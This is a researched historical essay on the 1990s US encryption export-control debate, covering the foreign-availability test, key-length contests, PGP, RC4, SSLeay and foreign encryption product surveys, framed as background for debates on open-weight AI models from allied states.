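# Foreign availability of strong encryption in the 1990s US export debate, and what it implies for open AI models from allied states

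## What did the United States control, and what did "foreign availability" mean in law?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the United States treated most encryption products as munitions. Companies needed a license, which they often could not get, to sell strong encryption abroad, meaning encryption with too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. Meanwhile, programmers in other countries, many of them US allies, were writing and publishing comparable software. Software firms, civil-liberties groups and some members of Congress argued that it was pointless to control something foreigners could already get. The Clinton administration defended the controls for most of the decade, then lifted most of them in 1999 and 2000.

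The software firms' argument rested on what export lawyers call foreign availability, which means that a comparable item exists outside the United States in sufficient quantity to make a US export control ineffective. The idea has returned in debates about open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a group of states forbids or requires licenses for AI systems above some level of capability, and a friendly country outside the group publishes a comparable model, critics of the rules can make almost the same argument. How far the precedent applies depends first on what the United States controlled and what its law required once a foreign equivalent existed.

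### Keys and how long they lasted

An encryption algorithm is a procedure for scrambling data. It uses a number called a key, and the same message comes out differently under different keys. In the simplest arrangement, the sender and receiver share one secret key. In a public-key system, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to that person, and a private key, which unscrambles it.

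A programmer writes an algorithm as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. Another program then translates it into object code, the instructions that a computer runs. According to Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, the rules of the late 1990s did not cover printed books, even those containing encryption source code, but they did cover the same text on a disk or web site.

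A key's length is the number of bits (ones and zeros) it contains. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number. Someone who intercepts a message and has no better method can try every key until one produces readable text. On average, they find the right key about halfway through, so the expected time in seconds is 2^(n−1) divided by the number of keys their machines test each second.

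The debate centered on three key lengths. Export-grade encryption, which was deliberately weakened so that US firms could ship it abroad, typically used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the federal government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, uses 56-bit keys, which allow about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. Strong products sold inside the United States often used 128-bit keys, which allow roughly 3.4 × 10^38.

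DES's 56-bit key was a compromise. IBM had earlier developed a cipher with a 128-bit key. According to *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service briefing last updated in January 2001, IBM reportedly shortened the key after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

From 1995, students, hobbyists and activists publicly timed searches for encryption keys, mostly in contests sponsored by RSA Data Security. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, entered with a machine it had built for the purpose. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* collects the results, and the main ones are listed below.

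| Date | Key | Who searched, and with what | Average keys per second | Time | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | Damien Doligez, about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 850,000 | 8 days | just over half |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, about 250 computers at Berkeley | 28 million | 3.5 hours | about a third |
| Early 1997 | 48-bit | Germano Caronni's group, up to 5,000 machines | 144 million | 13 days | 58% |
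| Mid-1997 | 56-bit DES | Internet volunteers, up to 14,000 machines in a day | 4.8 billion | about 90 days | 52% |
| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | distributed.net, a volunteer network | 19 billion | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | EFF's purpose-built machine | 89 billion | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | EFF's machine with distributed.net | 199 billion | 22 hours 15 minutes | 22% |

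The first of these searches targeted the exportable version of SSL, the protocol that protects web sessions. Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key and announced it in *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995). He wrote that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used. In his view, the exportable protocol was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break but strong enough to stop amateurs, and it failed to stop amateurs. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995), objected that nobody would tie up 120 workstations to steal one credit card number when cheaper ways existed. That objection was fair in 1995, but seventeen months later a student completed such a search in an afternoon.

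DES took longer to break, and official estimates had made it look safer than it was. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning, 1997) reports an NSA estimate that a 56-bit search would take one year and 87.5 days on a $30 million Cray supercomputer. The estimate may well be right for that computer, but a general-purpose supercomputer is an expensive way to try keys. The cryptographer Michael Wiener had published a design in 1993 for a $1 million machine, made of special-purpose chips, that would need 3.5 hours, but nobody had built one in public.

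EFF then built a smaller one in under a year for less than $250,000. The group said it wanted to counter officials' claims that governments could not read DES traffic, or could do so only with months of work on multimillion-dollar networks. Rambus' *DES Key Search*, a page on the project, lists more than 37,000 search units, which works out to about 2.5 million keys a second per unit.

Luck made the last two results faster than typical. At its average speed, the EFF machine needed 9.4 days to try every DES key, so a typical search would have taken nearly five days, not 56 hours. According to EFF (1999), the combined effort in January 1999, which included nearly 100,000 personal computers, was testing 245 billion keys a second when it found the key. At that rate, a typical search takes about 41 hours. The policy conclusion still holds, because a small nonprofit could now read a DES message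 within a week. The EFF machine could have tried every 40-bit key in twelve seconds.

None of this threatened 128-bit keys. At the January 1999 speed, an average search would take some 2 × 10^19 years. Even if search speeds had doubled every eighteen months from then on, a 128-bit key would have taken 108 years to become as weak as DES was that January. Even a 64-bit key, which RSA set as a challenge in 1997, lasted until 2002, when distributed.net found it with the help of more than 331,000 volunteers (Fisher 2002, *Distributed.Net Team Deciphers Message Encrypted in RC5-64*).

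Key length determines only the maximum security a system can have, though. Denning recalls that Goldberg and David Wagner could find Netscape's keys in less than a minute, whatever their length, because the browser did not generate them randomly enough.

### Two export laws

Two statutes governed exports. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President drew up a Munitions List of defense articles, and the State Department licensed their export through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Export Administration Act of 1979 covered civilian goods with military uses, which the Commerce Department licensed through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR covered only items not on the Munitions List, so a product's classification determined which law applied.

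Until late 1996, nearly all encryption was on the Munitions List. Category XIII of the list covered any cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Nine exceptions put narrower products under the Commerce Department. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (Altman and McGlone) describes the common ones: bank machines and interbank transfers, password protection, checks that nobody has altered a message, data compression and pay television. Each exception depended on the product's purpose, not the strength of its algorithm.

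"Export" also had a wide meaning. An engineer might have exported software by carrying it out of the country on a floppy disk, or exported technology by giving it to a foreign colleague in the United States.

The State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls formally decided which products needed a license and whether to grant one, but Altman and McGlone write that in practice the department relied almost entirely on the NSA for both decisions. The department sometimes refused an export that the NSA was willing to approve, typically because of the destination country, with China as the usual example.

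The 40-bit rule was a policy within this system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys and had an expedited procedure for transferring mass-market software to Commerce. DES could go to some US-controlled subsidiaries and to financial institutions. Many exporters believed that 40-bit products were outside the licensing rules altogether, which Altman and McGlone list as a common misconception.

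The NSA's work depends on reading foreign messages, and weaker encryption made that easier. By the agency's own estimate, a Cray supercomputer that needed more than a year to find a DES key would find a 40-bit key in ten minutes. Because no law restricted encryption inside the United States, export control was the NSA's only effective means of limiting the strength of the encryption foreigners used. But as Altman and McGlone also note, it did not affect products that foreigners developed themselves.

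The FBI had a different concern, which was to remain able to read what it obtained through lawful wiretaps and searches. According to Denning, its computer forensics team encountered encryption in 2% of 350 cases in 1994 (about seven) and in 5 to 6% of 500 cases in 1996 (25 to 30). The increase worried the bureau, though the numbers were small.

Export rules could also aid domestic policing by weakening the encryption sold to Americans. Software companies complained that it was impracticable to develop separate products for home and abroad, and a company that sold one version everywhere would have to sell Americans the version weak enough to export. Some companies still sold a stronger version at home, including Netscape, which offered a 128-bit browser there.

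Officials hoped that key recovery, earlier called key escrow, would satisfy everyone. It lets a third party, and through it the government, obtain the key to encrypted data. Denning describes two designs. In one, the software encrypts the message key under a public key belonging to the user's organization and attaches the result to the message, so the organization can always open it. In the other, an archive holds a copy of each user's private key. Police with legal authority could then go to whoever held the recovery key, and the length of the message key would no longer matter to them.

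Businesses had reason to want key recovery for stored files, since an employee who loses a key can lose the company's data with it. There was much less demand for it in phone calls and other transmissions, where losing a key doesn't lose any data. The market was therefore least likely to supply key recovery for transmissions, where the FBI most needed it for wiretaps. The administration used export licenses to encourage firms to develop it. From the end of 1996, a firm could export products with key recovery at any key length, and could export 56-bit products without it if the firm agreed to develop a recovery system within two years.

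### The foreign-availability test

The idea that foreign supply should limit US controls was older than the encryption dispute. In 1977 Congress told the President not to control goods that were freely available elsewhere, unless he found that the absence of controls would harm national security. Congress wrote a fuller version into the *Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979), and amendments in 1985 and 1988 made the test much more demanding for the government. The amended Act, which was on the books in the 1990s, required the Secretary of Commerce to continuously review foreign supply and to drop the license requirement for an item that met four conditions.

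The item had to be available in fact to the countries the control targeted, which during the Cold War were mainly Communist states. Supply from an ally counted, even if that ally took part in joint controls with the United States. Congress provided that the item's presence on an ally's own control list was not, by itself, credible evidence of effective control, so the government had to consider whether the goods got out. The test was narrower for exports to friendly countries and excluded goods that an ally released only under license in cooperation with the United States.

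The foreign item also had to be of comparable quality. The Secretary could weigh cost, reliability, durability, spare parts, maintenance and scale of production. These criteria suit machine tools but fit software badly. A program needs no spare parts, and the list omits things that matter to a buyer of encryption, such as whether the code has a hidden flaw or works with everyone else's. The Secretary could, however, consider other factors.

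The law set no number for "sufficient quantity." Its meaning depended on the last condition, that foreign supply make the license requirement ineffective in achieving its purpose. For national-security controls, that purpose was to keep other countries from making significant military gains at US expense. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so the quantity condition hardly matters for it, and the argument is mainly about quality and purpose. One good foreign program defeats a control meant to deny a foreign army a cipher, but a few specialist programs abroad may not defeat a control meant to keep strong encryption out of the ordinary products that most people use.

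The procedure favored the exporter. A US firm that wanted to sell a 56-bit file-encryption program and knew of a similar German one could have filed a claim backed by catalogues, manuals or trade articles, if the Act had governed its case. The original 1979 text had ruled out uncorroborated claims from applicants, but after the amendments the Secretary had to accept a written claim supported by reasonable evidence unless reliable evidence contradicted it. The Secretary then had four months to decide and one more to publish the outcome, and no other department had to agree. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the license requirement lapsed. An industry and government advisory committee could also certify foreign availability itself, and the Secretary then had 90 days to respond to the committee and to Congress.

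The President could keep a control in place despite a finding of foreign availability by determining that removing it would harm national security. The Secretary then had to publish the decision, its basis, and its estimated economic cost. The President had to notify two committees of Congress and open negotiations with the supplying governments to end the supply. If the supply continued after six months, the license requirement ended, though the President could extend that period once, by twelve months, by certifying to Congress that the talks were making progress. The original 1979 law set no time limit on the override, but the amendments gave the government at most eighteen months to end the foreign supply through negotiation.

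The foreign availability test did not help encryption exporters, because it limited licenses under the Export Administration Act, and their products needed licenses under the Arms Export Control Act, which has no such test. The nine ITAR exceptions had no such test either. Altman and McGlone note that a program outside those exceptions needed a license, however easily a foreigner could download an equivalent. Exporters could not challenge the classification in court, because the law bars courts from reviewing the Munitions List. Their remaining option was to ask the State Department to transfer the product to Commerce, and the department listened to the NSA on those requests.

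When commercial encryption moved to Commerce at the end of 1996, President Clinton set the terms in Executive Order 13026 (reprinted in the U.S. Code), which also made the foreign availability test inapplicable to it. The statutory test therefore never bound the government during the decade on the products at the center of the dispute. Exporters could cite foreign availability to officials, judges and legislators, but they had no enforceable right based on it.

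### 1991 to 2000 in outline

- **1991.** Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, releases the free encryption program PGP, and copies soon circulate abroad.
- **1992.** The State Department begins expedited treatment of mass-market software with 40-bit keys.
- **1993.** The Clinton administration proposes the Clipper chip, a telephone-encryption device with key escrow.
- **August 1994.** Clinton keeps the Export Administration Act's controls in force by emergency order.
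- **August 1995.** Doligez finds a 40-bit export-grade key in eight days.
- **October to December 1996.** The administration announces its key-recovery policy and transfers commercial encryption from State to Commerce. The Justice Department gains a vote on licensing.
- **May 1997.** Commerce opens exports of encryption designed for financial transactions, at any key length, after a one-time review.
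- **1998.** EFF breaks DES in July. The administration frees 56-bit exports from the key-recovery condition, and in December the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and other states coordinate export controls, agree to review mass-market encryption above 64 bits.
- **1999.** In May a federal appeals court strikes down the encryption licensing rules as a prior restraint on speech. In September the administration announces that it will let encryption of any key length go to most users abroad.
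- **2000.** Commerce issues the new rules in January and loosens them further in October for 23 countries, among them the members of the European Union.

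## How did strong encryption come to be published outside the United States?

Some of the strong encryption available abroad in the 1990s was American code that had left the country. Programmers in Europe, Australia and Canada wrote much of the rest themselves from published descriptions. US export rules gave the government some control over the American code but very little over the foreign code, so each program's origins matter, though several programs had mixed origins.

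### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in the first half of 1991 to encrypt email. He was in a hurry because a crime bill before the Senate included a resolution that makers of communications systems should let the government read the traffic on them. Zimmermann (1995) explains in *Author's preface to the book* that he gave PGP away so that it would be circulating before the government could suppress it.

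On June 5, 1991, Phil Zimmermann sent his encryption program, PGP, to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. As Zimmermann recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Hoeltje put it on Peacenet, an Internet service for political activists with users all over the world. Goen uploaded it to bulletin boards around the country and posted it to Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer passed new messages on to others. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advisory and had little effect on how Usenet spread the message, though Zimmermann thought at the time that it controlled where the posting went.

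The next major version of PGP was written largely outside the United States because of patent law. Public Key Partners held the patent on RSA, the public-key method in PGP, and had threatened to sue Zimmermann if he kept distributing the program. The patent applied only in the United States, so a team in Europe and New Zealand did the programming, with design guidance from Zimmermann, according to *PGP 2.0 Announcement* (Lankester, 1992). On September 3, 1992, Branko Lankester released version 2.0 in Amsterdam and Peter Gutmann released it in New Zealand. Version 2.0 used a Swiss cipher, IDEA, and could show its prompts in six languages besides English. Americans could import it, but ITAR forbade exporting a copy once it was in the United States.

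The announcement left out Hal Finney, who had also worked on version 2.0 and lived in the United States. Zimmermann kept Finney's name out of his preface because prosecutors could easily have reached Finney, and added it later in a footnote. Claims from these years that a program was written entirely abroad need some caution, because admitting to American help could expose the helper to prosecution.

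US Customs took an interest soon after version 2.0 came out. In February 1993 agents from San Jose telephoned Zimmermann to say they were flying out to interview him, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. Prosecutors took the matter to a federal grand jury and subpoenaed his email records. He could communicate with his former collaborators abroad only through lawyers.

Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the Internet himself, which fits his later account of giving it to friends who did. The government dropped the case on January 11, 1996. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reports that the US Attorney declined to prosecute anyone over the 1991 posting and would not discuss why. *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), a post to the cypherpunks list, quotes the US Attorney's assistant, William Keane, telling the *Wall Street Journal*, "I caution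 people against concluding the Internet is now free for export." The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether posting source code to a newsgroup counted as exporting it.

By the time Zimmermann wrote his preface, PGP was the usual program for encrypting email in many countries. He thought the investigation had made it more popular, though he is not a neutral witness. The NSA had apparently feared, among other things, that PGP's source code would teach many people to write strong public-key software. The evidence for this is a single remark that Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the agency, made to Zimmermann in 2004. Zimmermann retold it in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021).

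### The RC4 disclosure

RC4 was a cipher that RSA Data Security licensed to Apple, Lotus, Microsoft and others while keeping its workings secret. Someone made them public in September 1994, first on the cypherpunks list on September 9, according to Chen's *Pandora's Mailbox*. Five days later sterndark (1994), a pseudonymous Usenet user, copied the code to the cryptography newsgroup sci.crypt in a 263-line post. Anyone with a licensed copy of RC4 could check the code by running both versions with the same key and text, and the results matched.

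Nobody established who had done it. The sterndark posting attributed the code to reverse engineering of the object code in RSA's products. In *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, King (1994) assumed instead that a licensee had broken a nondisclosure agreement. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, called it misappropriation and said that Customs and the FBI were investigating. He also said that existing systems were as safe as before. This was reasonable, because a sound cipher's security depends on the secrecy of the key, and DES, for example, had been public since the 1970s.

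According to *RC4 article in Saturday (Sept 17) New York Times* (1994), a summary of John Markoff's report, Bidzos also worried that the NSA might withdraw RSA's permission to export RC4 with 40-bit keys. He suggested that RSA had received this permission in return for a promise to keep RC4 confidential. The year before, however, the NSA had told an inquirer that the secrecy was RSA's wish and that the agency would be delighted to see RC4 published. In any case, American firms went on exporting 40-bit RC4, but a programmer anywhere could now write software that worked with theirs.

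### PGP on paper

Printed source code offered a legal way to export encryption. In 1995 the MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a book, and Zimmermann said in the preface that readers could scan it back into a computer. He was applying to the State Department to release the book from the munitions rules, as it had already done for Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which also contains source code. The department refused to release a diskette of Schneier's code, and that refusal went to court. Zimmermann thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

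In the largest such operation, in 1997, Zimmermann's company printed the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes, more than 6,000 pages in all, and had them shipped to Europe, where volunteers scanned them. In June, *Re: New PGP signatures* (1997) appealed on the cypherpunks list for proofreaders outside the United States. Each would get 100 pages and needed only a computer that could run the error-correction program. The books included check values calculated from the text on each page. If the scanner had read the letter l as the digit 1, the values didn't match, and the proofreader knew to recheck the page.

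More than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours, or about ten minutes a page, scanning and correcting the books of PGP 5.0 source code, according to an account that Financial Cryptography (2008) quotes. They then compiled the text into PGP 5.0i, the international version. Nobody had exported a controlled item, because the regulations did not cover the books and the electronic copy was made in Europe. Practice made the work faster for version 5.5, when scanning and correcting some 5,000 pages took roughly 100 hours between Christmas and January 5, or a little over a minute a page.

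A publisher who wanted its code abroad could therefore get around the ban on exporting electronic source code by printing and mailing it, with a delay of a few months at most. The ban was a much greater obstacle for anyone who wanted the code of an unwilling publisher. Netscape and Microsoft, for example, did not print the source code of their browsers.

### Rebuilding a published algorithm

A cipher is a short, exact procedure, so once a description of it is public, a competent programmer can implement it without the designer's help. Most foreign programmers therefore did not need leaked files or printed source code.

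RC4 shows how little code an encryption program needed. The program starts with a list S of the numbers 0 to 255 in order and uses the key to shuffle it. It first sets a counter j to 0. Then, for each position i from 0 to 255, it adds S[i] and the next byte (eight bits) of the key to j, and swaps S[i] with S[j]. When the key runs out, the program returns to the key's first byte. All sums wrap around at 256, so 255 plus 1 gives 0.

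To encrypt, the program resets i and j to 0. For each byte of the message, it adds 1 to i, adds S[i] to j, and swaps S[i] with S[j]. It then looks up the number at position S[i] + S[j] and compares it with the message byte, bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The receiver, who has the same key, generates the same numbers and repeats the comparison, which restores the message.

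The procedure is the same for any key length. A 40-bit key feeds five bytes into the shuffle and a 128-bit key feeds in sixteen, so a programmer who wrote the export-grade version had also written the strong one. A new version was also easy to check, because its output had to match the original's exactly.

Eric Young, a programmer in Brisbane, found that a usable product takes more than a cipher. In April 1995 he was looking for what he called a mindless project when his friend Tim Hudson suggested Netscape's SSL protocol. In *SSLeay* (1995) he lists the material available to him. He had written a DES library years before, and someone had posted what looked like RC4 to sci.crypt. He also had the specification of IDEA, which James Massey and Xuejia Lai had designed at ETH Zurich, and a public Internet document described MD5, a method of making a short fingerprint of a message. Even with all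 this, he found that he had badly underestimated the job.

By August 1995, a free library called SSLeay could communicate with Netscape's servers and browsers (Young, 1995). Young wrote all of it himself, nearly all outside working hours, while Hudson added it to programs for file transfer, remote login and the web. Early users found it buggy, and Young kept fixing it. By 1998 it also handled the two later versions of the SSL protocol. In *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ*, Hudson and Young (1998) say they coded it from scratch using only public documentation. That is fair, except that RC4, the cipher in Netscape's exportable browser, was public only because of the 1994 disclosure.

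In Finland, Tatu Ylönen of Helsinki University of Technology wrote SSH in 1995, after an intruder had collected passwords from the university's network. SSH encrypts the connection when someone logs in to a remote computer, and Ylönen gave the program away with its source code. A Finnish company, Data Fellows, later sold a commercial version with 128-bit and 168-bit ciphers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes the company's customer list, which included NASA and the US Air Force. Data Fellows also made anti-virus software, and the list does not show which customers bought SSH.

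Other projects chose their location with export law in mind. Theo de Raadt ran OpenBSD, a free operating system, from Calgary, Canada, and its developers built in strong encryption and shipped it worldwide. In 1999 they produced OpenSSH from an early free version of Ylönen's program. John Gilmore, an American co-founder of EFF, started FreeS/WAN to encrypt traffic between computers running Linux. Programmers outside the United States wrote it, and the project accepted no code from Americans.

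FreeS/WAN had that policy because, as Hecker explains, the US regulations also covered technical assistance by Americans and foreign-made programs that incorporated controlled American components. A single routine from a programmer in California could have brought all of FreeS/WAN under US re-export rules. The controls kept Americans from writing any of the code but did not prevent the project.

### How a 40-bit browser made a 128-bit connection

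Strong encryption required strong software at both ends of a connection. An SSL browser and server compare the ciphers they support and use the strongest one they share, so a full-strength foreign server could use only 40-bit encryption with an exported American browser.

Programmers outside the United States added strong encryption to web servers early. In 1995 Ben Laurie, a British programmer, combined SSLeay with Apache, a free web server, and published the result as Apache-SSL. C2Net, a California company, sold a packaged server called Stronghold built on the same software (OpenSSL, 2018). Browsers were harder. Most people used Netscape's or Microsoft's, and neither company published its source code before 1998, so foreign firms had to work around browsers they could not modify.

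Brokat, a company founded near Stuttgart in 1994, found one for banks. Its product, X-PRESSO, went into service in October 1996 at Bank 24, the online subsidiary of Deutsche Bank. Steptoe's *BROKAT Announces U.S. Government Approval For Re-Export* (1997) reprints the company's description, and Hoffman and colleagues list the ciphers. A customer's session went roughly like this:

1. The customer opened the bank's web site in an exported copy of Netscape Navigator or Internet Explorer. Any encryption on this connection used a 40-bit key.
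2. The bank's server sent back an applet, a small program in the Java language that the browser downloaded and ran. The applet contained Brokat's own encryption code, so it did not need the browser's.
3. The applet contacted a security server at the bank, and the two agreed on a new 128-bit key. They used RSA for this, which let them set up a shared secret over a line that others might be watching.
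4. When the customer ordered a transfer, the applet encrypted the order under the 128-bit key, with IDEA for example. The result then traveled over the browser's ordinary connection, inside the 40-bit layer if there was one.
5. The security server decrypted the order and passed it to the bank's own systems.

Anyone who recorded the session and found the 40-bit key by brute force would still have faced a second layer of encryption with a 128-bit key. But the customer had to receive the genuine applet, because a fake one could have sent the password anywhere.

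Customers did not have to do anything to install the software, which probably explains much of its success. Andrews (1997), in *U.S. Restrictions on Exports Aid German Software Maker*, reported that Brokat had grown from 30 employees to 110 in a year and had more than 30 large financial customers. He put Bank 24's Internet customers at about 110,000. Six months later, Brokat announced that just over 15,000 people were using its Java application there, and the company had no reason to understate the number. Brokat also used encryption mainly to attract banks, and earned most of its money from the larger systems that connected their computers to the Internet.

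C2Net's SafePassage instead ran on the customer's own computer. The browser's export-strength connection to SafePassage stayed within that computer, and SafePassage opened a separate full-strength connection to the bank. SafePassage's developers worked outside the United States, and InternetNews' *C2Net Software Signs Three Overseas Banks* reports early sales. The drawback was that every customer had to install the software.

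American companies got permission for something similar in June 1997, eight months after Bank 24 had started. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that Microsoft and Netscape had negotiated for many months to export strong encryption for banks, which US rules treated more leniently because banks generally have to keep detailed records of transactions. Microsoft (1997) announced its version in September. The exported browser used a 128-bit key if it found a special certificate on the bank's server, and otherwise it generally fell back to 40 bits.

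The exported browser thus already contained strong encryption, and only a check on the certificate restricted its use. Fortify for Netscape, a free program by the Australian Farrell McKay, altered the user's installed copy of Netscape to offer 128-bit encryption to any server that supported it.

The same export law also limited how American banks could use Brokat's X-PRESSO. They could buy it freely, but sending its applet from a server in the United States to a customer in Europe would have been an export of strong encryption. In October 1997 the Commerce Department cleared the applets for transmission abroad and let US banks ship the servers to their foreign branches, without requiring key recovery for either.

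### The rule on sockets

This ingenuity would have been unnecessary if American firms could have shipped their products without encryption but with a defined point where the program could call outside encryption code. A customer in Munich could then have bought an American browser, downloaded SSLeay from Australia, and connected the two in a few minutes.

The export rules blocked that route. Hecker explains that a program "specially designed or modified" to use encryption software counted as encryption software even if it contained no encryption. People in the trade called such programs "crypto with a hole". A general-purpose interface that could be used for encryption among many other things presumably remained legal. Microsoft could export Windows with a socket for encryption modules because Windows accepted only modules that Microsoft had digitally signed, so users could not add a strong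 foreign one on their own.

Without this rule, foreign availability would have undone the controls much sooner. Good foreign libraries existed from 1995 on, but the programs people used were mostly American, and the rule kept the libraries from being combined with them. That is why Brokat sent an applet, C2Net put a second program beside the browser, and Laurie had to distribute changes to Apache's source code instead of a simple plug-in.

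The weak point of US export controls was published source code. On March 31, 1998, Netscape released the source code of its browser under the name Mozilla, after removing the encryption and the parts of the program that called it. An Australian group including Young and Hudson restored both, using SSLeay, and published a browser with full-strength encryption, called Cryptozilla, within about a day. Outsiders with the source code could write their own interface for encryption, whereas with a closed product they had to work around the manufacturer, which most users didn't bother to do.

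### American firms that went abroad

Some US companies had their encryption developed in other countries. Hoffman and colleagues name PGP, RSA and Sun as firms that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship products under looser rules. C2Net had used overseas developers in much the same way from the start.

In May 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company in which it held a minority stake. The arrangement was legally delicate because the ban on American technical assistance applied to Sun's own engineers. Sun said Elvis+ had worked from specifications Sun had already published, without Sun's help. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into whether that was true.

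In January 1999, RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Brisbane around Young and Hudson, who already knew how to do the work. A *Wired* story on Linux Today describes the purpose as bypassing the US restrictions and securing the two engineers. One of them had built a free library partly on the posted RC4 code, whose posting RSA had called a misappropriation. The library stayed free under other programmers, who had taken it over and released their first version, under the name OpenSSL, on December 23, 1998.

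## How much foreign encryption was there, and was it as good?

By 1999, programmers outside the United States had written strong encryption for email, web servers, remote logins and online banking, but a few good programs don't show that the foreign supply was large. People who argued about foreign availability often failed to distinguish whether foreign products existed, whether they protected data as well as American ones, and whether many people used them. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, and the surveys of the period mostly measured whether products existed.

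Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a security company in Maryland, kept a database of encryption products from April 1993 to December 1997. In May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues, from George Washington University and the laboratory that had run the TIS survey, updated the foreign part of the database. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) made a new count.

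| Date | Who counted | Foreign products | Countries | US products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | TIS | 264 | 21 | 288 |
| December 1996 | TIS | 570 | 28 | 823 |
| December 1997 | TIS | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | Hoffman and colleagues | 805 | 35 | not updated |
| February 2016 | Schneier and colleagues | 546 | 55, including the US | 304 |

### The industry's count

The Software Publishers Association, the trade body for PC software makers, commissioned the TIS work. Walker (1993), the president of TIS, described the method to a House subcommittee. His team gathered names from trade journals, reference guides, association members and requests on the Internet, then asked vendors for their product literature. At least two people read each item, and where possible someone phoned the vendor to clear up technical points. Neither organization was neutral. The association wanted looser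 export rules, and TIS sold an email encryption program that it could export only in a 40-bit version, which had found no customers.

Of the 264 foreign encryption products counted by October 1993, 123 used DES. If those 123 worked as described, they were stronger than the 40-bit products that American firms could usually export. Britain accounted for 86 of the 264 and Germany for 33.

TIS also ordered PC file-encryption programs, which arrived within days from companies in Israel, Britain, Denmark and Germany. A Russian one came through a British distributor. Walker called the programs "in every case first rate implementations of DES", although he listed the Russian program as using GOST, a Russian cipher. He did not say how his staff had tested them.

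The yearly rise in the totals is weak evidence that foreign firms were catching up. The foreign share of listed products fell from 48% in October 1993 to 41% in December 1997. The definition also seems to have widened, since the 1993 survey left out voice and fax products and the later database had categories for both.

### The government's study

In late 1994 the President's National Security Advisor ordered a study of the market for encryption software. FAS's page *PRD/NSC 48* describes the order as a response to industry claims that export controls did nothing for national security. The Commerce Department and the NSA finished the study in July 1995, and Commerce released a censored version in January 1996. The NSA had at least as much at stake as the software companies, since the controls protected its ability to read foreign messages.

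The Commerce Department did the market research. In *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, Reinsch (1996), the under secretary responsible for export controls, said that commercial officers at 31 US embassies had reported on local demand and the American share of it. The department also sent questionnaires to about 200 companies, but only 36 producers of encryption software completed them, a response Reinsch called disappointing.

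The NSA obtained and examined 28 encryption programs from 22 producers in 10 countries, finding some of them through the TIS database. According to Banisar's (1996) online summary, *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability*, 21 of the programs purportedly used DES and seven used their makers' own ciphers. The NSA found some of the programs less secure than advertised, but the public version of the report omits how many and what their faults were because the passage with the results is classified.

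That finding need not contradict Walker's. A program can implement DES correctly and still be weak, for instance because it derives the key from a four-letter password or leaves the unencrypted original on the disk.

The study separated two markets. In general-purpose software, such as word processors and databases, American companies held about 75% of foreign markets, and Commerce found no foreign product of this kind with encryption features. In programs that people bought specifically for security, American firms faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel. Markets for security programs tended to be national, partly because a local vendor could work closely with its customers. Sources in 14 countries said that US controls limited the American share of their market, while sources in seven saw little or no effect.

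Buyers had no good way to measure an encryption product's strength, so they relied on advertised features, price and the maker's reputation. Reinsch accepted that foreign products advertised as using DES had hurt American competitiveness, whether or not the advertising was accurate.

Where foreign encryption was weak, the export controls could cost American companies money and still serve the NSA, which wanted them. Suppose a Danish manufacturer bought a badly written "DES" program instead of a 40-bit American one that worked as advertised. The American firm lost the sale, but the NSA could perhaps still read the Danish company's files. This weakens the argument, often made by opponents of the controls, that they hurt exporters without helping the NSA.

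### What the 805 products included

Americans for Computer Privacy, a computer-industry lobbying group, paid for part of the 1999 update. Two of the five authors worked for NAI Labs, the research arm of the security company Network Associates, which had absorbed TIS's research division. In the three weeks it had, the team posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of its new entries with web search engines.

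Eight countries supplied nearly three-quarters of the products: Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. All were allies of the United States or on friendly terms with it. The team also listed 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries, but the company count includes some that only distributed products.

The team reported 149 new products, and the total rose by exactly 149, so it seems to have removed none of the 656 older entries. It is hard to believe that none of those products was discontinued in seventeen months. Some of the "new" products may also have been new only to the researchers. For example, Mexico's count rose from one to six, which they attribute to discovering a company founded in 1996.

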